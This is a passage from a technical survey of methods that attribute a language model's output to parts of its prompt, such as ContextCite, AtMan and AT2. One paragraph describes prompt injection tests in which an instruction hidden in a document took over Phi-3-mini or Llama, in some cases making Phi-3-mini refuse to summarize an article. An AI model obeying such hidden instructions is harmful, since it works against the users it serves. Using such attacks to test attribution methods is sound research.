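A surrogate should predict what the model does under masks it was not fitted to. To test this, Cohen-Wang and colleagues drew new random masks and, for each one, added up the scores of the sentences it kept. They then computed the rank correlation between these sums and the model's actual probabilities of the statement. This correlation is called the linear datamodeling score, and it equals 1 when the surrogate puts all the new masks in the right order.

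Suppose three sentences have scores of 3, 1 and 0. A mask that keeps only the first gets a predicted value of 3, one that keeps the other two gets 1, and one that keeps the first two gets 4. If the actual probabilities are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.6, the predicted values are in the right order and the result is 1. Scores ten times as large would give the same result, so the test does not measure their size. The new masks also remove about half the sentences, like the old ones, so a good result is limited evidence about what happens when a single sentence is removed from the full prompt.

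A test that deletes the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences covers part of that gap, because it starts from the full context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran both tests on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, using Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out effects, attention weights, gradients and the similarity between each sentence and the statement. Attention weights came close to ContextCite on Llama but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

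This saves more computation when the context is longer. The news articles had 32 sentences on average, so using 32 masks takes about as much computation as calculating every leave-one-out effect exactly. The Wikipedia articles in another dataset averaged 166 sentences, and the longest had 872. Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that 32 masks require 32 times as much computation as generating the answer, although the runs can be done in parallel and the same masks can be reused for every statement in the answer.

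Prompt injection attacks can test ContextCite because the cause of the model's output is known. The experimenters hid an instruction in a document, kept the cases where the attack worked, and checked whether ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first. It did for 90 of 91 attacks on Llama 3 8B. On Phi-3-mini, it did for 90 percent of 20 handwritten attacks and 85 percent of 22 attacks generated by an optimization algorithm.

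One of ContextCite's apparent failures was probably a correct attribution. The optimized attacks were meant to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarize an article. For an article about Tupper Lake in New York, ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a war protester who set himself on fire. Phi-3-mini refused to discuss that topic even without the attack.

These are strong results for finding a dominant cause. But a hidden instruction that takes over the answer is unusually easy to find, and most sentences have subtler effects.

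### Where a sparse linear surrogate fails

Repeated facts are a problem because the answer changes only when every copy is gone. Suppose *m* sentences state the same fact and the logit falls by *A* if all of them are missing. With half the sentences removed at random and no penalty, the coefficient of each copy is

$$\frac{A}{2^{\,m-1}}$$

With two copies, each gets a score of half of *A*, but with five, each gets only a sixteenth of *A*, so the five scores add up to less than a third of the effect of removing all five sentences.

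A statement can also depend on the context through an earlier part of the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues imagine a model that writes that a man was born in 1990, then adds that he is 34 years old. Only the birth year comes from the context. When ContextCite scores the second statement, it feeds in the first one unchanged, so the model can still work out the age after the sentence giving the birth year is removed from the context. That sentence may therefore get a score close to zero.

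ContextCite works less well when it scores single words instead of sentences. On a dataset of reading questions that require arithmetic or counting, it still matched or beat the alternatives, but its surrogate's predictions for unseen masks were less accurate. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that an answer may depend on many words, which would make the scores less sparse, or that words interact more strongly than sentences do. They advise users to check the surrogate's predictions on a few held-out masks before trusting an explanation.

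Some questions require two facts from different sentences, each useless without the other. A surrogate can represent this with a term for the pair, but 100 sentences form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, far too many to fit individually. SPEX and ProxySPEX, two methods from 2025, assume that only a few of these interactions matter. SPEX chooses its masks so that an algorithm from signal processing can identify the large interactions, even with about 1,000 units, but it needs tens of thousands of runs. ProxySPEX fits an ensemble of decision trees to the model's responses to perturbed prompts and reads the interactions off the trees, which takes about a tenth as many runs. Because the trees are fitted to the original model's responses, the scores still describe that model, despite the method's name.

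### Staying close to the original prompt

Unlike ContextCite, MExGen's version of LIME, called C-LIME, perturbs only a few units at a time, so its samples stay close to the full prompt and its coefficients should be closer to leave-one-out effects. It uses a fixed number of samples per unit, such as ten. MExGen also includes L-SHAP, which estimates a unit's Shapley value by perturbing only that unit and its neighbors. L-SHAP takes little computation for long texts, but it cannot detect interactions between distant sentences.

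Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared these methods by removing up to 20 percent of the tokens in order of their scores. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, where a higher value means a larger change in the output. Log-probabilities were available for DistilBART and Flan-T5. The larger Flan-UL2 returned only text, so its explanations and test both used a similarity measure, and values are comparable only within a row.

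| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | Partition SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM summaries, DistilBART | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| XSUM summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, DistilBART | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Questions about a paragraph, Flan-T5 | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

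C-LIME scored highest or tied for highest in four of the five rows. With log-probabilities, it was only slightly better than leave-one-out effects, which take fewer runs. The gap was wider for Flan-UL2, perhaps because removing one unit often leaves a generated summary unchanged or changes it erratically, and fitting a surrogate to many samples averages this out. For a short prompt and a model that returns log-probabilities, there may be little reason to fit a surrogate.

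### Explaining one model with another

Running a large commercial model hundreds of times is expensive, so some methods use a smaller model for part of the work. The explanation may then describe the smaller model instead of the one that generated the answer.

RoPE-LIME's scores may not explain the model that wrote the answer. GPT-4o-mini writes an answer, and Qwen-8B, a small open model, computes how probable that answer is under perturbed versions of the prompt. RoPE-LIME fits a linear model to these probabilities to score each part of the prompt, giving more weight to perturbed prompts whose Qwen embeddings are close to the original's. The scores therefore show which parts of the prompt make the answer likely for Qwen. Suppose GPT-4o-mini could produce a date from its training, but Qwen could produce it only if the prompt contained it. RoPE-LIME would give the sentence with the date a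 high score, even though GPT-4o-mini could have given the same answer without it.

Picov and Goru tested RoPE-LIME against human labels, not against GPT-4o-mini's responses to perturbed prompts. They marked the five words they judged most influential in each of 50 exam questions, then compared RoPE-LIME with gSMILE, an earlier method that queries GPT-4o-mini for every perturbation. Both methods used 60 perturbations. The chance that a marked word ranked above an unmarked one was 0.563 for RoPE-LIME and 0.431 for gSMILE, where random scores would give 0.5. RoPE-LIME was only slightly better than chance, and agreement with human labels would not show that Qwen and GPT-4o-mini rely on the same words.

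RoPE-LIME also has a sampling scheme called Sparse-K. Picov and Goru say that the number of samples it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of units, but in the settings that scored best, they multiplied the logarithm by a factor proportional to the number of sentences. On questions with nine to eleven sentences of context, Sparse-K scored 0.622 against the sentences that people marked as evidence, compared with 0.498 for leave-one-out sampling. The 0.622 is the best result from several settings tried on the same examples, so it probably overstates Sparse-K's advantage.

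*Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model only to select the part of a long document to explain. LIME is applied to the small model to score the document's paragraphs. The highest-scoring ones are kept and split into sentences, and the process repeats. The large model then runs on versions of the prompt with words removed only from the selected region, and LIME fits the final scores to its outputs. The final scores therefore describe the large model, but words outside the region selected using the small model can never get a score.

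Liu and colleagues tested this on yes-or-no questions about legal contracts and scientific papers. On the contracts, with GPT-4o as the large model, the area over the perturbation curve was 0.481 when Qwen3-30B-A3B selected the region and 0.489 when GPT-4o selected it. On the papers, the figures were 0.287 and 0.291. Letting the cheaper model choose the region lowered the score only slightly.

Plain LIME scored exactly zero on both datasets, as did explanations computed entirely with the small model. Plain LIME was likely to do poorly, because 1,000 masks for a contract of several thousand words gave it fewer data points than coefficients. The exact zero is more surprising, since removing 100 words should shift a probability at least slightly. The test may have recorded only whether the answer switched between yes and no. If so, zero means the answer never switched, and the explanations may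 have been better than the score suggests.

### Training an explainer in advance

*Sentence-Level Attribution* trains a network in advance instead of fitting a surrogate to each prompt. The training data are prompts and the target model's answers to them. A first network learns to assign a score, called an energy, that is low for a prompt and the answer the model produced for it, and high for mismatched pairs or answers from other writers. A second network learns to select prompt sentences so that the selected ones have low energy with a given answer sentence and the rest have high energy. After training, the second network explains a new answer in one pass without querying the target model.

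Training the network takes 20,000 queries. LIME used 1,000 per prompt in the same experiments, so the trained network uses fewer queries in total only after 20 prompts. That threshold rises if LIME gets fewer masks per prompt. Compared with a method that uses 32 runs per prompt, as ContextCite does, the threshold would be 625 prompts. However, ContextCite needs log-probabilities, while the trained network needs only text.

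The trained network learns which prompt sentences tend to go with which sentences in the target model's answers. A prompt sentence can match an answer closely without having influenced it, so *Sentence-Level Attribution* calls its method observational, not causal. In tests, the first network ranked the right prompt sentence above a distractor on the same topic 95.4 percent of the time. But another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the test cases, so they show that the network can recognize a logical connection, not that the target model used it.

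On the biographies, LIME with regenerated text did better than the trained network. The table shows the differences between keeping and removing the selected facts, on three measures of how much of the original sentence remains.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B: trained network | Llama 3.1 8B: LIME | Gemma 2 9B: trained network | Gemma 2 9B: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical implication | 0.108 | 0.131 | 0.228 | 0.250 |
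| Sentence similarity | 0.023 | 0.301 | 0.023 | 0.298 |
| Log-probability | 0.124 | 0.421 | 0.204 | 0.421 |

LIME scored best on all three measures, narrowly on the first and by a wide margin on the other two. The comparison doesn't control for how many facts each method selects, and selecting more facts gives a method an advantage in both halves of the test. Even so, these results suggest that the trained network uses fewer queries than LIME but gives less faithful explanations.

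### Leave-one-out effects with a guarantee

None of these methods is guaranteed to give accurate scores for a real language model. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for leave-one-out effects if the model meets a certain condition. Computing these effects directly takes one run for each of the *n* tokens or passages. The paper's algorithm estimates all *n* effects with a number of runs that does not depend on *n* once the prompt is long enough.

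The method requires a way to remove a token gradually. Let $w_i$ be 0 if token *i* is fully present and 1 if it is absent. For values in between, the model multiplies the token's share of attention by $1-w_i$ in every layer and rescales the weights so that they still add up to one. At $w_i = 1$ the result is the same as deleting the token while all the others keep their original positions. If $\phi(w)$ is the log-probability of the original answer and $e_i$ is the vector that removes only token *i*, then

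$$\phi(e_i) = \phi(0) + \frac{\partial\phi}{\partial w_i}(0) + \frac{1}{2}\frac{\partial^2\phi}{\partial w_i^2}(0) + \dots$$

Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a neural network, gives the first two terms for every token at once. The later terms are harder. Let *A* be half the matrix of second derivatives, so that the third term is its diagonal entry $A_{ii}$. Computing the whole matrix would be too expensive, but one pass can multiply it by a random vector *g*. The entries of *g* are independent complex numbers with a mean of zero and a mean squared size of one. Then

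$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Ag)_i\,\bar g_i\big] = \sum_j A_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g_j\,\bar g_i\big] = A_{ii}$$

where the bar denotes the complex conjugate. The entries for other tokens cancel out on average, so a single pass gives a noisy estimate for every token. The algorithm treats the higher-order terms in a similar way, combines the estimates from many random vectors after discarding extreme values, and computes the noisiest effects exactly.

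The guarantee requires the model to be stable, which means that the higher-order terms shrink quickly. For a fixed chance of success, the number of runs is then at most proportional to

$$\min\left\{n,\ \frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}\right\}$$

where ε is the permitted error relative to a constant that measures how strongly the output responds to the weights. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm limited to this kind of query can do better by more than a constant factor.

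The constant factors are large. With ε = 1/16 and 95 percent confidence, the settings in the proof require about 15,000 runs, so computing the effects directly takes less work for any prompt with fewer units than that. Each run also takes more work than an ordinary one because it computes several orders of derivatives. The algorithm may need far fewer runs in practice, but the guarantee doesn't cover that case.

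Liaw and colleagues tried the algorithm with Llama 3.2 1B on one prompt containing twelve short passages, one of which answered a question about a color-changing coating. They computed that passage's effect exactly and used eight random vectors to estimate the effects of the other eleven. The estimates varied less than those of an older sketching method with the same number of vectors. The size of the terms fell over the first four orders, which is consistent with stability but cannot establish it for all orders or for other prompts. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept and note that twelve direct runs might have been faster.

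The guarantee covers only the accuracy of the estimate. Even an exact leave-one-out effect can be a poor explanation, because it is zero for a fact that the prompt states twice. The algorithm also needs white-box access, since it computes gradients and changes the model's attention weights.

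## Suppressing attention to a token inside the model

AtMan (short for "attention manipulation") scores each token of a prompt without changing the text. It reduces the attention the token receives throughout the model and measures how much less likely the answer becomes. In *ATMAN*, Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) designed the method for large generative models, including ones that accept images as well as text. Aleph Alpha, the German AI company where several of them worked, built the method into its products.

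### How AtMan works

AtMan uses the target's loss, which is the negative of its log-probability, averaged over the target's tokens. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and the target, and record the loss.
2. Run it again, but multiply every attention score for token *i* by 1 − *f* before the softmax, in every layer and every head. Deiseroth and colleagues set *f* to 0.9, so each score shrinks to a tenth.
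3. Subtract the first loss from the second. The difference is the attribution for token *i*.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the *n* tokens.

In symbols, with $s_{ji}$ as the score that position *j* gives to token *i*:

$$\tilde s_{ji} = (1-f)\,s_{ji}, \qquad I_i = L_{\text{token } i \text{ suppressed}} - L_{\text{original}}$$

In the paper's example, the prompt is "Ben likes to eat burgers and" and the target is "fries". The original loss is 1.72, which corresponds to a probability of about 18 percent for "fries". Suppressing "burgers" raises the loss to 14.2, a probability of less than one in a million, so "burgers" gets a score of about 12.5. The first version of the paper, by Deb, Deiseroth and colleagues (2023), also shows the losses for the other five words, which range from 0.89 to 2.29. Suppressing two of these words lowers the loss below 1.72, making "fries" more likely, so their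 scores are negative.

The same operation can steer what a model writes. Aleph Alpha's *Attention manipulation (AtMan)* gives the example of a text about Lucas, who likes soccer and basketball. The model continues the text with Lucas playing soccer, but suppressing "soccer" makes it write that he plays basketball with his friends. A negative value of *f* is meant to amplify a token instead.

Deiseroth and colleagues motivate the score with influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if a particular training example had been missing. They use attention suppression as a stand-in for that change but don't derive one from the other, so the evidence for AtMan comes from its tests.

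### Suppressing repeated information

Like any method that changes one token at a time, AtMan can miss information that appears in more than one token. Such repetition is especially common in images, because a model divides a picture into patches and several of them may show parts of the same object.

AtMan's solution is to suppress similar tokens together. It computes the cosine similarity $c_{ik}$ between the embeddings of tokens *i* and *k*, and multiplies the attention scores for token *k* by

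$$1 - f\,c_{ik} \quad \text{if } c_{ik} \ge 0.7$$

and leaves them alone otherwise. With *f* = 0.9, the chosen token keeps a tenth of its score, a token with a similarity of 0.8 keeps 28 percent, and a token with a similarity of 0.6 keeps all of it. The resulting number describes the effect of the whole group, although AtMan assigns it to one token.

This clearly improved the results on images. For text, it should catch repeated words better than repeated facts, because the similarities come from the first embedding layer, before the model has combined any words. For example, "born in 1990" and "34 years old" would not count as similar. Deiseroth and colleagues suggest that similarities from a separate model such as BERT might work better for text.

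They chose 0.9 and 0.7 by trying a range of values on a sample of images, then used the same settings for text. In that search, masking single tokens always did worse than mildly suppressing a token along with its neighbors. But those two options differ in both how strongly they suppress and how many tokens they affect, so the search is weak evidence that partial suppression is better in itself.

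### The SQuAD test

Deiseroth and colleagues tested AtMan on text using SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages in which people marked the answers. They gave each passage and question to GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, and used AtMan to score how much each passage token influenced the answer. They measured precision as the share of the total score that fell on the marked answer. The passages averaged 153 tokens and the answers 3.4, so scoring every token equally would give a precision of about 2 percent.

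| Method | Mean precision | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Gradient times input | 51.7 | 61.4 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 72.7 | 77.5 |
| AtMan | 73.7 | 81.8 |

The second column of numbers leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. All three competing methods use gradients, and Chefer and colleagues' method combines them with attention weights. Their method was one point behind AtMan on mean precision and slightly ahead on mean recall. Attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers without using the output, had a precision of 23.1.

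The marked answers served as the ground truth, so this test measures plausibility, not faithfulness. The two should agree more here than on most tasks because the answers are copied from the passage, which is why Deiseroth and colleagues chose the dataset. Still, GPT-J may have known some answers from its training. In those cases, a faithful method would give the marked words low scores and do worse on the test.

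Deiseroth and colleagues didn't compare AtMan with any other perturbation method on SQuAD. They tried LIME and SHAP but found them too slow, because both methods needed several hundred thousand runs of the model. LIME's default is only 5,000, and ContextCite later used 32 for whole sentences. A simpler comparison would have been to delete one token at a time, which takes as many runs as AtMan. Without it, we can't tell from the SQuAD results whether suppressing attention to tokens is any better than deleting them.

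AtMan can also score longer pieces of text by suppressing all their tokens at once. In one example, Deiseroth and colleagues split an employment contract of about 500 tokens into 50 pieces, so scoring them took about 50 runs. When the question was which country the contract was based on and the target was "United States", AtMan highlighted the passage that mentioned Michigan. It found nothing relevant in the contract when the question was how many wheels a bike has.

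Aleph Alpha's *Explainability* recommends treating low scores of this kind as a sign of hallucination, meaning that the model made the answer up. That inference is unsafe because the model could correctly answer "two" to the bike question from what it learned in training, without any influence from the contract.

### Memory and time

Gradient methods have to keep the model's intermediate values in memory until they have calculated the gradients. AtMan only runs the model forward, so it needs little more memory than an ordinary run. In Deiseroth and colleagues' measurements, Chefer and colleagues' method needed more than twice as much. Aleph Alpha's research code repository, *AtMan*, lists the RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, as enough to explain an image with AtMan. The same example with Chefer's method requires an A100, a much more expensive data-center processor.

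AtMan uses less memory than gradient methods but takes longer. On a model with 34 billion parameters, AtMan fit into the 80 gigabytes available, while Chefer's method did not. But scoring every token in a prompt of 1,024 tokens takes AtMan about 1,024 runs, while a gradient method needs one forward and one backward pass. Explaining an image of 144 tokens took AtMan between one and three seconds of total computation, about ten times as long as Chefer's method. In that test, 16 perturbations were processed at once and the model was spread over four stages. The runs are independent, so more hardware would shorten the wait.

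### When suppression raises attention

AtMan's formula is flawed because multiplying an attention score by 0.1 doesn't always reduce the attention weight. It moves the score towards zero, and zero has no special meaning in a softmax, which depends only on the differences between scores.

Multiplying a token's attention score by 0.1 to suppress the token increases its weight if the score is negative. In a head that attends to two tokens, where the second has a score of 0, a score of 4 gives the first token a weight of 0.98. Multiplying that score by 0.1 gives 0.4, and the weight falls to 0.60. But if the first token has a score of −4, its weight is 0.02. Multiplying by 0.1 gives −0.4, and the weight rises about twentyfold, to 0.40.

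Scaling a negative score toward zero can also raise the attention weight of a token that already dominates. Scores of −1 and −5 give the same weights as 4 and 0 because the difference is the same, but scaling the −1 to −0.1 raises the first token's weight from 0.98 to 0.99. An AtMan score may therefore combine the effects of some heads attending less to the token and others attending more.

Adding a negative number to the score avoids the problem. Adding log *c*, with *c* between 0 and 1, multiplies the exponential of the score by *c*. If the original weight was *a*, the new one is

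$$a' = \frac{c\,a}{1 - a + c\,a}$$

which is smaller than *a* whenever *a* lies between 0 and 1. The table compares the two rules for a token whose only rival has a score of 0.

| Score | Original weight | Score × 0.1 | Score + log 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.002 |

Deiseroth and colleagues considered the additive rule in an appendix and thought it more natural in principle. On images, it did slightly better than multiplication when they suppressed single tokens and slightly worse when they suppressed similar tokens together. They kept multiplication for their main results.

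Aleph Alpha's explanation service has the better default. According to its documentation, *Explanation*, the service adds log 0.1 to the attention scores unless the user asks for multiplication. The multiplicative option also uses the lowest score in each row. The documentation prints this formula with two minus signs, but if the intent is to subtract the lowest score first, no score would be negative and scaling could no longer raise a weight. A later IBM tool for steering attention also adds a logarithm to the scores.

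### Complete blocking is deletion

Suppose we go further than AtMan and block attention to a token from every other position, in every layer and head. The prediction is then exactly what it would be if we had deleted the token and kept the other tokens' original position numbers.

Before the first layer, the vector at each position depends only on the token there and its position number, so the other positions contain nothing from the blocked token. In each layer, a position combines its own hidden state with those of the positions it attends to. No other position attends to the blocked token, so the others still contain nothing from it after every layer. Their attention weights are also the same as if it were missing, because the softmax divides all the weight among the remaining tokens. The model still computes a hidden state at the blocked position, but no other position uses it.

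So blocking "burgers" completely gives "fries" the same probability as it would have after the prompt "Ben likes to eat and", with "and" still in sixth place. The only exception is the last token of a prompt, because the model predicts the next token from that position. Complete blocking has an advantage over ordinary deletion because it doesn't shift the later words, but it still leaves the grammar broken.

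Deiseroth and colleagues expected AtMan to avoid the distribution shift caused by removing input. Leaving the text in place is not enough to avoid that shift, so any advantage must come from suppressing a token only partly, or only in some places.

With the additive rule, lowering *c* from 1 to 0 moves continuously from the full prompt to deletion. Liaw and colleagues' gradual removal follows the same path, with $c = 1 - w_i$. The published version of AtMan never reaches deletion, because even *f* = 1 only sets the scores to zero.

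Unlike deletion, suppression can be limited to selected layers. Deiseroth and colleagues tried AtMan in one layer at a time on images. No single layer worked as well as all of them together, though layers in the second half of the model had more effect than earlier ones. We should expect this if the model can pass the same information along in other layers.

### Attention knockout

Attention knockout blocks attention between chosen token positions to find where information moves. Geva and colleagues introduced it in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) to study how models complete statements of fact. For a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", an experimenter might stop the last position from attending to "Eiffel Tower" in a few neighboring layers. If the probability of "Paris" falls sharply, the prediction depended on that attention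 in those layers. Repeating the test on successively later groups of layers shows where in the model the attention matters.

Geva and colleagues concluded that the early layers gather many facts about the subject at the subject's position, and that attention then carries the relevant one to the end of the prompt. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeated the procedure with prompts in English and other languages, blocking attention in about six layers at a time. Accuracy fell most when the blocked layers were between 10 and 20, both for attention to the subject and for attention to the words expressing the relation, such as "is in the city of". The pattern was very similar across languages.

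A large fall is good evidence that a link matters, but a small fall is harder to interpret because the blocked information may have reached the last position another way. Geva and colleagues call this information leakage. The information may have crossed in an earlier layer, or it may pass through another token. For example, if the last position can't attend to "Eiffel" but can still attend to "in", and "in" attended to "Eiffel", the last position can get the information from "in". Geva and colleagues accept this limitation because they were looking for links that remain critical despite leakage.

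As an attribution method, knockout is therefore narrower than AtMan. It measures how much the model relied on a particular route, but a token can influence the output through many routes.

### Value zeroing

Blocking a token removes both the value it contributes and its key's effect on how attention is divided. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (Mohebbi et al., 2023) introduced value zeroing, which removes only the value.

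The method replaces the value vector of token *j* with zeros in every head of a layer. It then recomputes the layer's output at position *i* and measures the cosine distance from the original output. Repeating this for every pair of positions produces a table of how strongly each token depends on every other token in that layer. Mohebbi and colleagues argue that changing the input vectors instead would be unreliable, because it would also change the queries and keys, and therefore the attention pattern being studied.

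Blocking a token removes its contribution to the output and also raises the weights of the other tokens, whereas zeroing its value removes the contribution but leaves the weights unchanged. The difference matters most for a token with a large weight and a value close to zero. Zeroing that value changes almost nothing, but if the token's weight is 0.9, blocking it makes all the other weights ten times as large.

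Unlike raw attention weights, value zeroing accounts for the whole layer, including the feed-forward network. But it measures a change in a hidden state, and that change may not affect the output. It also measures the change as a cosine distance, which has no sign, so it cannot show whether a token made the answer more or less likely.

*How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) applied value zeroing to generative models and to models that fill in missing words, to find which earlier words shaped the hidden state at a target position. It rescaled the scores to add up to one for each context. The rescaled scores can be compared within a sentence, but they no longer show how much the context as a whole mattered.

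### What the methods measure in a one-layer model

In a large model, it is hard to say what these numbers ought to be. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, studied a model small enough for exact formulas, a sentiment classifier with a single attention layer. A special classification token attends to the words, and a linear layer turns the result into a number that is positive for favorable reviews. With one head, the output is

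$$f = \sum_t a_t\, y_t$$

where $a_t$ is the attention weight of word *t*, and $y_t$ is the number that the linear layer computes from the word's value vector.

Raw attention uses only $a_t$, so it is never negative and takes no account of $y_t$.

For long texts and a wide kernel, Lopardo and colleagues proved that LIME's coefficient is approximately proportional to

$$a_t\,y_t - a'_t\,y'_t$$

where $a'_t$ and $y'_t$ belong to the placeholder that replaces the word. LIME therefore takes the later layer into account and can give negative scores. Its result also depends on the placeholder: if the model treats the placeholder like the word, the coefficient is close to zero.

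The gradient with respect to the word's embedding has two parts:

$$\nabla f = a_t\,u + \frac{a_t\,(y_t - f)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,r$$

Here *u* and *r* are vectors that are the same for every word. The first part describes how a small change to the embedding would affect the word's value, and the second describes how it would affect the attention the word receives.

We can use the same model to work out what blocking a word measures. When the other weights grow to fill the gap, the output changes by

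$$f - f_{\text{blocked}} = \frac{a_t}{1-a_t}\,(y_t - f)$$

The effect depends on how the word's value compares with the output, which is the weighted average over all the words. The term $a_t(y_t - f)$ also appears in the second part of the gradient, because both describe a change in the attention paid to the word. Take the made-up review "pretty dull film", with an output of −1:

| Word | Attention $a_t$ | Value $y_t$ | Effect of its value | Effect of its presence |
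|---|---|---|---|---|
| pretty | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| dull | 0.3 | −4 | −1.2 | −1.3 |
| film | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The last two columns give the original output minus the output after zeroing the word's value or blocking the word. "Film" gets the most attention and has a value of zero, so zeroing the value changes nothing. But blocking it lowers the output from −1 to −2, because its half of the attention moves to the other two words, mostly to "dull". "Film" was raising the output by drawing attention away from "dull". This effect is real, but a reader who sees a high positive score would probably think the classifier treats "film" as praise.

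LIME's formula matches the value column, up to a constant factor, if the placeholder's value is zero. The formula leaves out the dilution because Lopardo and colleagues assume that the text is short compared with the model's maximum length and that their model also attends to the empty positions after the text. Under these assumptions, replacing one word hardly changes the attention to the others. Most language models do not attend to empty positions, so LIME's scores for those models would also include some of the dilution.

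The methods also gave different results on a real review. All gave "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and gradient times input marked it as negative. Only the average and the maximum of the attention weights ranked "popular" as the most important word. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that LIME and gradients extract more useful information than raw attention. Their formulas support this for a one-layer classifier, but may not carry over to deeper models, where each hidden state already mixes information from many words.

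### Learning which heads to use

The attention weights of some heads may still predict influence, even if the average over all heads does not. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use perturbation to find out which heads these are. Their method, AT2, gives part *i* of the prompt the score

$$\tau_i = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(i)$$

where $A_{\ell h}(i)$ is the attention that head *h* in layer ℓ pays to that part while the model generates the answer. The coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ says how much to rely on that head. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so AT2 learns 1,024 coefficients for it.

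AT2 trains on 2,000 prompts, with 32 random masks for each. Every mask removes about half of the tokens by blocking attention to them in all layers and heads, which amounts to deleting them without changing the positions of the others. AT2 then adjusts its coefficients so that the total score of the remaining tokens correlates with the logit of the answer's probability. Like ContextCite, AT2 uses a linear surrogate, but it learns one set of coefficients for the model instead of a new set for each prompt.

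In one example, Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about a football report by listing a kicker's field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to those three numbers in the report, while two others attended to unrelated words. Averaging attention across all the heads gave the top score to a seemingly arbitrary token. AT2 and a surrogate fitted to this prompt with 256 masks both identified the relevant tokens.

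Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared the methods on three models, using 400 prompts from each of six datasets. They used the same two kinds of test as for ContextCite, deleting the highest-scoring parts and predicting the effects of unseen masks. AT2 beat average attention and gradients on both tests, and did about as well as surrogates fitted separately to each prompt with many masks. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

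Once trained, AT2 takes less than half the time of one run of the model, while a surrogate of similar quality takes at least 32 runs. Training AT2 takes 64,000 runs, so it saves computation only after about 2,000 answers, or about 250 if the surrogate uses 256 runs. AT2 therefore suits a company that wants to show sources for every answer its model gives, but not a researcher with a handful of prompts.

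Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 to choose which passages to keep for questions that require two sources. The model answered better with only those passages than with all of them, or with passages selected using a 32-mask surrogate or average attention.

AT2 still has a weakness that Lopardo and colleagues found in raw attention, because it doesn't use the value vectors. If every head pays equal attention to "dull" and "superb", AT2 gives them the same score, even if one makes the answer more likely and the other less. Its accuracy also depends on the masks used to train it, which remove half of the prompt at a time, so AT2 learns to predict how the model responds to heavily damaged text.

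## Changing hidden states by noise, replacement and learned masks

Suppressing attention limits the information that other positions can get from a token. An experimenter can also overwrite the hidden states directly, at any layer and position, and then run the rest of the model. The result's meaning depends on what replaces the old state.

| Replacement | Question the result answers |
|---|---|
| All zeros | How does the output change if this state becomes a vector the model may never produce itself? |
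| An average over many texts | How much does this text's particular state matter, compared with a typical one? |
| The old state plus random noise | How sensitive is the output to the exact value of this state? |
| The state from another run | How much of the difference between the two runs passes through this state? |
| A learned filler, in as many places as possible | Which states can all go at once without changing the output? |

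### Representation erasure

In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased a word, a single dimension of the word embeddings or a unit inside a trained network, then ran the network again and measured how much worse it predicted the correct label. They erased a dimension or unit by setting its value to zero.

Let $S(e)$ be the negative log-probability of the correct label for example *e*, and $S_{\neg d}(e)$ the same quantity after erasing part *d*. The importance of *d* over a set of examples *E* is

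$$I(d) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} \frac{S_{\neg d}(e) - S(e)}{S(e)}$$

(The paper prints the numerator the other way round, which would make important parts negative, but the scores it reports for them are positive.)

Because the formula divides by the original loss, confident predictions get very large scores. If erasing a word lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.99 to 0.90, the score is about 9.5. A fall from 0.5 to 0.1 gives a score of only 2.3. In one of the paper's comparisons, "masterpiece" scored 104 in a bidirectional LSTM, a type of network that predates transformers, and 3.3 in a simpler recurrent network. Li and colleagues suggest that the LSTM is better at focusing on words that express sentiment, but some of the gap may reflect the LSTM's greater confidence.

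Using the correct label instead of the model's own prediction makes the method useful for finding errors. A negative score means the model does better without the word. In the positive review "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", "skip" scored −0.83, so erasing it removed most of the loss.

Li and colleagues trained small networks on tasks such as labeling parts of speech, using 50-dimensional word vectors called GloVe. Dimension 31 dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the networks, dimension 26 took over. When they removed both, importance spread over most of the other dimensions, and performance did not drop. Both dimensions correlate with word frequency. A large erasure effect therefore shows that a particular trained network relies on a dimension, but a network retrained without it may do the task just as well. In the networks' higher layers, importance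 was lower and more evenly spread, so no single unit mattered much.

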